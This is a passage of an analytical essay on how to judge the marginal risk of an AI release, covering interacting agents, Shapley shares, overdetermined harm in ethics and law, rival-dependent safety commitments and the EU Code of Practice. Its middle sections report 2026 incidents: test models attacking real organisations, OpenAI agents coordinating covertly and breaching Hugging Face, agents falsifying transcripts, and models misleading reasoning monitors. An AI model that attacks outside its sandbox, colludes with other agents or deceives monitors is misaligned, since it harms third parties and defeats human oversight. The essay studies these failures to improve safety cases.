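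*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI agents, gives some reasons to expect less correlation. AI companies maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most firms that build products on these models keep a backup from another company. A backup is less useful when a model gives harmful answers that nobody notices than when it stops working.

Some harms grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues mention chatbots that damage people's mental health, assist suicide attempts or give bad medical advice. In an invented example, a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 10 in every million each year, or 100 people. A larger company's chatbot has 50 million users and better safeguards, and seriously harms one in every million, or 50 people. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to match the small company's,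 its chatbot will harm 500 people a year, and the total will rise from 150 to 600. The small company's poor record does not reduce this added harm, because the larger company's users would not have used the small company's chatbot.

The total can also fall, from 150 to 105, if the larger company keeps its safeguards and wins over 5 million of the small company's users. Reviewers of this kind of harm therefore need to know where a model's users will come from as well as how often it harms them.

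### Models that interact

Some effects appear only when several systems operate together, as happened with pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after this software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed locally, their profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

Suppose there are two stations, and margins rise by 2 cents a litre once both have the software. The first station to adopt it changes nothing, and the second causes the whole increase. A regulator assessing one adoption at a time would approve the first. Once both have it, removing either system would cancel the increase, so each has a marginal effect of 2 cents. The two effects sum to 4 cents, twice the actual rise.

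Several researchers have shown formally that testing systems separately can miss risks that arise when they interact. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two AI agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither could reach it alone. For example, one of a bank's agents might be able to read customers' records but not send messages outside the bank, while another can send messages but not read the records. Each would pass a test for leaking data, but if the bank connects them, they can leak the records.

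Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of permissions for decades. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems carrying out tasks with several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed more than one ability at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such combinations are dangerous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that two agents that never request a dangerous program when working alone, whatever their input, can request one when working together.

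*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers failures of coordination, conflict and collusion between AI systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds cascades, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others and does more harm than any single agent could. Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models might exchange code and become harder to control, though this is speculation.

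*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) finds that changing the order in which models speak can change a group's answer, and concludes that safety depends mainly on how models are connected. That conclusion is too strong. The proofs show that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system, but better parts can still help. If the bank's first agent reliably refused to pass records to other agents, connecting it to the second would do no harm.

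Reviewers cannot test every combination of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the models in each can be connected in different ways. A developer can make the problem manageable by stating which other agents its model may work with and reviewing the safety case when a new connection is added.

### A calculation with three developers

Krueger first argued that, since there are between three and ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with an example in which it is far smaller. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each is equally likely to succeed first. The outcome depends entirely on whether the first such system is safe, because a safe one will stop more dangerous ones from appearing. There is a 90%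 chance that the first is unsafe.

With three developers, total risk is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers, total risk is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

With one developer, total risk is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

The third developer adds only 2.88 points. Each of the three can truthfully claim this figure by treating the other two as already present. Their marginal risks sum to 8.64 points, which leaves 80.64 points, or 90% of the total, not attributed to any developer. In life cycle assessment, attributional results are supposed to sum to the total, but marginal risks can sum to far less, as here, or to more, as with the petrol stations.

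The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the whole amount among the developers. Each developer's share is the average risk it adds when the developers enter one at a time, taken over every possible order. The first to enter adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. Each developer is first, second and third equally often, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points, and the three shares sum to 89.28.

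Krueger agreed that the original estimate was too simple but replied that it works better when risks are smaller. If each developer had a 0.8% chance of building the dangerous system instead of 80%, total risk would be 2.14%, and each developer's marginal risk would be 0.71 points. The three marginal risks would sum to 2.13 points, almost the whole risk. Marginal reasoning therefore leaves the most risk unassigned when disaster is already likely, which is also when assigning it matters most.

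The example also assumes that a third developer does not affect how the other two behave. Krueger notes that more competition might encourage them to take more risks. If the added competition cut the chance that the first system is safe from 10% to 5%, total risk with three developers would be 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

### Overdetermined harm in ethics and law

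Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when several people cause it and it would still have happened if any one of them had not acted. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, so someone who considers only the effects of each act would have to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit lists this reasoning among five "mistakes in moral mathematics" and argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

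Parfit defines the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example of the ten attackers who needed only one of two new models, that group consists of both developers.

The same test can clear a developer. In another case, X tricks a victim into drinking a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. Y then kills the victim painlessly, because this is the only way to save someone else. X alone could have prevented the death, so Y is not part of the group. A developer in World B could make a similar defence if it released a beneficial model only because an equally dangerous one was already public. The defence would fail if the developer had planned to release its model even without the other one.

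Parfit's test gives no clear answer when a harm needs several contributors but not all of them. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Any four of the mine operators could have prevented the disease by protecting the worker, so five groups tie as the smallest that could have done so. Each operator could also say that, given the others' negligence, its own made no difference.

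Four years after the book, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He instead judged each act by its expected effects, given what the person had reason to believe. When one of the two developers holds back, this prevents the ten attacks only if the other does too. If the chance of that is 10%, holding back prevents one attack on average, which the developer can weigh against the benefits of release. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) later offered a more precise account of the mistake that Parfit originally described.

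Courts have faced a related problem. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a claimant must normally show that the damage would probably not have happened "but for" the defendant's wrongdoing. The claimants in the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) could not show this, because they had developed mesothelioma after breathing in asbestos in more than one job and scientists could not tell which exposure was responsible. The judges relaxed the rule and required only proof that an employer had wrongly and materially increased the risk.

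In 2006, the same court decided that each employer should pay only a share of the damages. Parliament changed the law that year so that a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. In *Sienkiewicz*, the Court of Appeal had held a company liable even though it had increased the victim's exposure to asbestos by only 18%.

The ordinary test would be hard to meet after an AI catastrophe. Suppose one happens in World B after the new release, and nobody can tell which model the attackers used. The release accounted for 0.1 points of the 1.1% total risk, so there is only a 9% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without the release. Even if investigators proved that the attackers had used the new model, the chance would rise only to 17% (0.1 out of 0.6), and civil courts require more than 50%.

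The asbestos rulings only weakly support a different rule. The judges in *Fairchild* stressed that the liability was exceptional, as the House of Lords' *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006) notes. They also did not know which exposure had caused the disease. The five mines example poses a different problem, because everyone knows that there was more than enough exposure. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable, but they do not offer a full legal analysis.

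### Shares of blame and the choice of action

A developer can't decide what to do from its share of the blame, even if the blame is divided fairly. In the three-developer example, each developer's Shapley share is 29.76 points, but total risk falls by only 2.88 points if one developer drops out and by 89.28 points if all three do.

The first mistake in moral mathematics that Parfit describes is choosing actions by such shares. Suppose four people are about to save 100 trapped miners and do not need a fifth. A fifth person who joined them would have a share of 20 lives, but could save ten other people by going elsewhere. If the fifth person chose the larger share, those ten would die.

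The same mistake could keep a careful AI developer out of a race it would make safer. Suppose the third developer has a 40% chance of making its system safe, while the other two still have 10%. Its entry lowers total risk from 86.4% to 79.36%, because it might succeed before a less careful rival. Yet its own system has a 19.84% chance of killing everyone, and its Shapley share is 13.65 points. If it stayed out because of either figure, total risk would be about 7 points higher.

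A commenter on Krueger's post says this is how AI developers really justify their work, by arguing that they improve the odds of a good future. The argument is easy to abuse, since any developer can believe it is the careful one. It also depends on how other developers react. If the extra competition halved every developer's chance of making its system safe, total risk would rise to 89.28%, and the careful developer would have made things worse by entering.

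Shapley shares are more useful for dividing a bill. If a government made the three identical developers pay for the expected damage in advance, equal shares would cover all of it, while charges based on marginal risk would cover less than a tenth.

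## Whether assumptions about the deployment world can be trusted

A conditional verdict is only as reliable as its conditions. If a reviewer allows a release because hospitals install updates within a week, the verdict offers no protection once hospitals start taking three months. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that they had been wrong about conditions in their own testing and operations. Those conditions are much easier to check than the behaviour of hospitals, attackers or rivals.

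### Assumptions that failed in 2026

In its hacking tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A set-up mistake had left the machines online, and several models broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, knew the machines were online, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started reviewing about 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI announced a similar failure on July 21. The review began two days after that announcement and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

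The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but the review had missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR and described it in a September assessment. The false assumption had therefore lasted at least six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In July, it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought instead that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

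OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate test environments could not communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI later traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the unauthorised communication in late May but had not escalated it.

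Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew of it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch without realising that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI worked this out four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

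In the longest-lasting error, Anthropic assumed that its bioweapon filters covered the models it protected with them, but the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations for review. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic noticed the gap. Anthropic later screened the conversations with a model, and staff who read 92 of them found no clearly concerning misuse.

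Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while this gap was open and did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised the report's rating from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

### How sure a developer needs to be

A safety case may depend on many assumptions, and it can fail if any one of them is false. In World B, where attackers can already download an equally capable model, the example release adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. If some assumption is wrong and the model is really entering World A, where nothing comparable exists, it adds 0.8 points. Let p be the probability that every assumption holds. To stay within a limit of 0.2 points, the developer needs:

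0.1p + 0.8(1 − p) ≤ 0.2

The smallest p that satisfies this is six-sevenths, or about 86%. With ten independent assumptions, each would have to be about 98.5% likely. If each were only 95% likely, the chance that all ten held would be 60%, and the expected marginal risk would be 0.38 points, nearly twice the limit.

The calculation is harsh because it treats every failure as equally bad, when many would matter much less. But a developer would struggle to justify being 98.5% sure of anything about its rivals, given that Anthropic was wrong about its own filters for eleven months.

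### What a developer can know about its rivals

Williams and colleagues explain that a company that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker must judge whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged.

At the first step, the company may overestimate the rival's model, because developers sometimes exaggerate what their models can do and their test methods differ. A rival might report that its model solved 80% of a set of hacking tasks when given 20 attempts at each, while the company gave its own model only one. If the company takes the score as proof of a dangerous ability, it may weaken its protections in response to a threat that does not exist.

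The second step can lead to the opposite mistake, underestimating the rival's safeguards. An outsider can ask the rival's model dangerous questions and count the refusals, but this will not show whether the rival later bans the account. Two companies can also get similar protection by different methods, one by training its model to refuse and the other by filtering the answers. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Someone who relied on Anthropic's descriptions of its filters in 2025 would instead have overestimated how much traffic they covered.

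Third, the company has to work out which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without meaningfully raising total risk. The answer depends on how the models' risks combine. A company that got the first two steps right could still get this one wrong by assuming that attackers would find the rival's model as easily as its own.

If a company had an independent 80% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting all three right would be only 51%. The errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has reasons to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. None of the companies explains in its framework how it would carry out the three steps.

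Cooperation would help with the first two. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which gave each company better evidence than public statements would. Open-weight models are even easier to check, because a developer can download one, run its own tests and see whether the safeguards survive retraining.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A developer that assumes attackers cannot download a comparable model also needs to estimate how long this will remain true. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of around three months on its capabilities index. AISI estimated a lag of six to ten months from its own tests that year. These estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap shrank from a year to three months. They also all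 predate the models of 2026.

Based on the 2025 figures, a developer releasing the world's most capable model could expect it to have no downloadable equal for three to ten months. A model two months behind the frontier at release might have only one month. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. If a review of the most capable model took as long and began on release day, it might finish just as a downloadable model caught up.

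The average time rivals take to match a model can mislead in either direction. Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases, and rivals may take longer than usual to match an improvement that large. A downloadable model can also match a closed one on general benchmarks but be worse or better at the particular task that worries a reviewer.

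When the assumption fails, a limit on marginal risk becomes easier to meet, but the failure can undermine safety cases that rely on attackers lacking an ability. For example, a developer might hold back a hacking model while defenders use it to repair software, assuming that attackers will have nothing similar until the work is done. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after three months, any unrepaired flaws would be exposed.

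### Estimates of land-use emissions from corn ethanol

Economists have spent almost two decades trying to predict how much forest and grassland farmers elsewhere will clear when a country turns corn into ethanol and food prices rise. An attributional assessment counts only the emissions from the ethanol's supply chain, so it in effect treats the emissions from this clearing as zero.

Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change*, used a model of world agriculture to estimate emissions from land clearance caused by biofuel production. They assumed that the United States would produce an extra 56 billion litres of corn ethanol a year, using corn from 12.8 million hectares. They estimated that farmers around the world would respond by cultivating 10.8 million new hectares, each releasing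 about 351 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, for a total of about 3.8 billion tonnes. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, this is 104 grams per megajoule of fuel. Including these emissions changed the estimate for ethanol from 20% less than petrol to nearly twice as much.

Most later estimates were much lower. The Californian figures come from the state's fuel regulator. For comparison, petrol's total emissions are a little over 90 grams.

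| Source | Land-use emissions of corn ethanol, grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule |
|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 |
| California, 2009 | 30 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 |
| Plevin and colleagues, 2010 | 21 to 142 |
| California, 2015 | 20 |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | 4 |

Most of the gap between the first estimate and the third comes from how much new farmland each assumed. Searchinger and colleagues expected farmers to replace 84% of the land that ethanol took from food and feed. In *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010), Hertel, Golub and colleagues put the share at 28%. In their model, higher prices led people to consume less and farmers to get more from each hectare, and the leftovers from making ethanol replaced some animal feed.

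The estimate also depends on how many years the emissions are spread over. Hertel and colleagues calculated that clearing land released 800 grams for each megajoule of yearly production, which works out to 27 grams per megajoule over 30 years or 40 over 20. Plevin, O'Hare and colleagues (2010) varied many such inputs at once in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Biofuels' Indirect Land Use Change Are Uncertain but May Be Much Greater than Previously Estimated*. The range in the table covers 95% of their results, and the most extreme assumptions gave results from 10 to 340 grams.

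Economists still disagree about whether corn ethanol helps or harms the climate, despite further research and decades of records on crops, prices and land. Scully, Norris and colleagues concluded in *Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States* (2021) that ethanol's total emissions were 46% lower than petrol's. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues found in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) that they were probably at least 24% higher. Anyone estimating how attackers and rival developers will respond to a model release has far less evidence to work with.

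The 2008 figure was probably too high, but it drew attention to an effect that earlier assessments had missed. Leaving the effect out because nobody could measure it precisely would have meant treating it as zero, which was almost certainly wrong. A developer that ignores how rivals will respond to its release similarly assumes that their response will have no effect.

Regulators acted without waiting for agreement. California gave every fuel a score that included a single official estimate of land-use emissions, and lowered the estimate for corn ethanol when the models changed. American law required ethanol from new plants to have at least 20% lower emissions than petrol. In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the reduction for efficient new plants at 21%, with a 95% range from 7% to 32%, and approved them based on the 21% estimate. In 2015, the European Union limited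 fuels made from food crops to 7% of the energy used in transport. It required fuel suppliers to report estimated land-use emissions but did not count those emissions when deciding whether a fuel qualified.

The European limit has an advantage for uncertain cases because it restricts the damage even if the estimate is badly wrong. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers may use a model's hacking abilities until the evidence improves. An official estimate like California's is easier to apply, but politicians can change it. In 2025, the US Congress ordered officials to stop including the disputed estimate of indirect land-use emissions in the calculation for a clean fuel tax credit.

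### Ranges and cautious assumptions

One way to handle this uncertainty is to publish ranges, as Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report does for new kinds of biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the company put the chance that any given threat actor tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. If ten actors were in a position to try, multiplying these figures would give a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

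The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top may be too low, given how often large states have pursued such weapons. Readers can at least see which numbers to dispute. But a range can settle a decision only if the regulator says beforehand which part of it counts. If the American rule had required the whole range to be at least 20%, the same estimate would have disqualified the ethanol the agency approved.

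A developer can instead choose cautious assumptions, so that when they are wrong, the risk is usually lower than assumed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology, then retrained them to let through many more harmless requests. Until then, biologists with ordinary questions had to go elsewhere. Starting with strict filters makes sense when the company can loosen them in weeks but cannot undo an attack.

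Pessimistic assumptions can also be too cautious in combination. If a reviewer makes ten independent assumptions, each with only a 10% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is one in ten billion. A better method is to be pessimistic about the two or three assumptions that affect the verdict most and realistic about the rest.

### Monitoring and expiry dates

Developers can also check their assumptions after release, but the failures of 2026 show how this monitoring can fail. At Anthropic, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that might have revealed the problem. OpenAI had the information but did not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

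Models can mislead the monitors that watch them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, to make it look as if they had run a different command. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the most worrying case because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

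A monitor is therefore more useful if it does not depend on the system it is checking. Every week, a developer could send a harmless test message that should trigger the biological filter, using each route by which people reach the model. If the filter failed to block one, staff would know within days that it was off. They could check that a machine is offline by trying to connect to the internet from it. Mowshowitz also recommends giving every output some chance of inspection, however harmless it looks, so that a model cannot learn which activities nobody checks.

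An expiry date requires the developer to review the safety case again even if no warning has been triggered. The date should leave enough time to finish a new review before any of the assumptions is likely to fail. If a safety case relies on a six-month lead over open-weight models and a review takes three months, the next review should start three months after release.

The date can also depend on events. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot risk report, mainly about Claude Opus 4, that listed the conditions under which it would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, so it did not need a new report. This saves effort when little has changed, but it works only if the conditions include changes outside the company as well as differences between models.

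The information in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was already a month old when the report appeared. Reports come three to six months apart, so just before the next one, readers will be relying on information that is four to seven months old. That is longer than the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag.

Expiry dates are less effective against assumptions that were wrong from the start. The February Risk Report gave Anthropic a chance, nine months after the error began, to discover that its filters did not cover contractors. Anthropic missed the problem because nobody had listed contractor platforms as something to check. Renewing a safety case should therefore include a new search for missing assumptions, preferably by people who did not write the original case.

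### What a developer can verify, forecast and change

Developers should handle an assumption differently depending on whether they can check it. The table sorts some common ones.

| Assumption | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Filters cover every route to the model | Verify by sending test messages |
| Test machines are offline | Verify by trying to connect from them |
| A downloadable model has a dangerous ability | Verify by testing it |
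| A rival's online model has weak safeguards | Verify in part, with the rival's help |
| Few attackers will try to build a weapon | Forecast |
| Hospitals will keep installing updates quickly | Measure today's speed, forecast the rest |
| Rivals will need six months to catch up | Forecast, allowing for the effect of its own release |

An assumption should rarely go unverified when an easy test would settle it. Forecasts should have wider ranges and expire sooner. The assumption in the last row is the most difficult to handle, because the release itself can make it false.

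Mowshowitz lists several ways Anthropic's models speed up other developers. Rivals use Claude to help build their own systems, learn from Anthropic's research, and raise more money once a new model has shown what is possible. Some also train their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents this practice, which is called illicit distillation. A distilled model may pick up dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

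A release that helps a rival finish its model sooner can add risk even if the developer's own safeguards are perfect. For example, an online model in World A might have filters that stop every attacker, so total risk stays at 0.1% a year. Without the release, an equally capable open-weight model would appear in six months and raise total risk to the 1.0% of World B. If the release helps a rival finish that model two months early, attackers have it for two extra months, and the added risk is 0.9 percentage points × 2/12, or 0.15 points. If the rival finishes three months early, the added risk is about 0.23 points, which exceeds the marginal limit of 0.2 even though no attacker has used the developer's model.

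The release can also make the world safer if defenders use the model to repair software before the open-weight version arrives. A developer that counts this benefit should also count the rival's head start, and estimate both against the same forecast of what would have happened without the release.

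## How competitor clauses and legal rules shape the baseline

A developer's policy towards its rivals can change the world its safety case assumes. If a company announces that it may lower its safeguards whenever a competitor does, the competitor has to take that response into account. The safeguards each company expects from the other then depend partly on both companies' policies.

### A game with two developers

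Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and each chooses strong or weak safeguards. Attackers always use the less protected model, so strong safeguards protect the public only if both developers have them. Each developer values that protection at 4 points. Strong safeguards reduce a developer's payoff by 2 points, and if only one developer has them, it also loses customers worth 3 points to its rival.

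| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −5, B gets 3 |
| A has weak safeguards | A gets 3, B gets −5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Without a rule, each developer does better with weak safeguards, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose weak safeguards and score 0, although each would score 2 if both chose strong ones. Anthropic described this collective action problem.

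Now suppose that A and B both start with strong safeguards and each may lower them to the other's level. If B weakens its safeguards, A follows. If both instead start with weak safeguards and each must match the stronger of the two, A can improve its safeguards knowing that B has to follow, so A gains 2 points instead of losing 5.

Letting a developer weaken its safeguards after a rival does might also discourage the rival from defecting. B gets 3 points from defecting only while A keeps its safeguards strong. If B expects A to follow quickly, it expects to end up soon with 0 points instead of the 2 it would get if both kept strong safeguards. But this threat works only on a rival that values safety. A developer that places no value on protecting the public gets −2 when both have strong safeguards and 0 when both have weak ones, so it defects anyway. If A then follows, as permitted, two companies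 have weak safeguards instead of one.

The game also assumes that a developer loses customers by keeping strong safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and staff. If a developer gained customers worth 3 points from its rival by being the only one with strong safeguards, it would keep those safeguards whatever the rival did, and neither rule would be necessary.

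### OpenAI's promise to stay more protective

OpenAI's competitor clause lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, provided they remain "more protective" than the rival's. It does not specify by how much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests, and a rival with an equally capable model stops only 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still comply. The clause therefore allows a large initial drop, but it would prevent a downward spiral if the rival had adopted it too, because the rival would have to stay above OpenAI and so could not use OpenAI's 61% to justify its own 60%.

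OpenAI's other main condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, might prevent that drop. If 100 attackers split evenly between the two models and never switch, 25 get past the safeguards before the change and about 40 afterwards, so OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards at a higher level. If all 100 use the rival's model, 40 get through either way, and OpenAI may lower its safeguards. The decision depends on how many attackers would switch, which OpenAI has to estimate.

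Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards planned for each dangerous model are sufficient. OpenAI tells the committee to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI promises to announce a change and stay more protective than its rivals when it lowers the safeguards it requires. Read literally, those promises do not cover the committee's ordinary judgements, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without any announcement.

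The law may discourage companies from using such clauses. Williams and colleagues think a company would face a stronger liability claim if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor. The company could hardly argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Anthropic's three commitments

Three commitments in Anthropic's current policy depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

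| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
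| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

One careless competitor can prevent both promises of delay from applying. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two rivals can show that they have contained the risk. If the third cannot, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases these promises do not cover, but it does not commit to one.

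Missing evidence also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to match its rivals unless it can confirm that they are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Since companies know little about one another's safeguards, OpenAI's rule is safer in this respect, although Anthropic maintains some protections whatever its rivals do.

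Williams and Freund welcome the commitment to match better safeguards because it supports a "race to the top", and hope other companies will copy it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, suggests how much such matching could achieve. It scores the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54%. These scores measure written commitments, so the effect on safeguards could be much smaller.

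A company can avoid these commitments by not drawing the conclusions that trigger them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would have required expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead has a similar weakness, since finding clear evidence of a lead could oblige it to delay. This already matters because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research.

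### Relative standards in rail and aviation

European rail's principle of "globally at least as good" shows that a relative standard can make products safer. Suppose the best signalling system in service fails dangerously twice in ten million hours. A manufacturer would have to show that its new system fails no more often. If the new system fails only once in ten million hours, regulators can expect that rate of the next one.

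The rail principle uses the existing state of the art to set a minimum for new systems. OpenAI's clause instead allows the company to do less than it had planned, based on a comparison with a less protected rival. Rail companies also answer to a regulator, whereas an AI company makes the comparison itself and benefits from a favourable result. The rail principle would still be of little use if the existing systems were unacceptably dangerous.

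Biosecurity reviewers occasionally permit more risk because similar risks already exist. According to Williams and colleagues, they may consider the added risk of one more laboratory working with a virus fairly low if several others already work with it. But these laboratories are strictly regulated, whereas an AI company that cites a rival's model may be comparing its own model with one that no authority has approved.

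Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could cite a competitor's deaths to lower its own standards. Aircraft manufacturers once had commercial reasons to want common standards. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how pilots performing stunts at county fairs dominated American aviation in the 1920s. In 1923, 179 of their accidents killed 85 people. The stunt pilots opposed federal licensing because they feared they could not operate under it. Manufacturers wanted federal safety standards because people who associated flying with death would not buy airline tickets.

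In the game's terms, the other companies were losing customers because of one company's weak safeguards. AI developers face the same problem when users can see the harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and people stop trusting all chatbots. They have less commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because customers have not yet seen what a careless developer could cause.

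### Acceptable risk in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets each signatory decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the company must justify its criteria and include a safety margin. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must confirm the framework containing these criteria at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and record and explain any later changes. This makes it harder for a company to loosen its criteria at the time of release.

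Under the Code, a company may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which most naturally means attributed risk, the harm that comes about through the model. However, the Code describes weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and gives no date or set of tools to compare against. In World B, where attackers can already download an equally capable model, a company could argue that the barriers were already low.

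For security, the Code explicitly allows comparison with other companies' models. A company does not have to protect a model's weights from theft if someone has published the weights of a more capable one, since a thief could download the better model. Equal capability is not enough, so the new model in World B would still need protection. This exemption is stricter than Google DeepMind's clause, which covers models that are not meaningfully different from public ones.

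The Code does not specify which capabilities to compare for this exemption, and a model that is weaker in general might still be better at designing a dangerous virus. One open-weight release can also remove this security duty for many weaker models.

Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether companies may make similar comparisons when choosing other safeguards, such as filters. The drafters wrote an exemption for security but none for these safeguards, which suggests that a company can't justify weak filters by pointing to a rival's. But a company writes its own justification for accepting a risk, so it could try to include the comparison there.

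### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code contains a relative test closer to the rail principle. A company can avoid some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Such a company does not have to, for example, give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release or publish a summary of its safety report.

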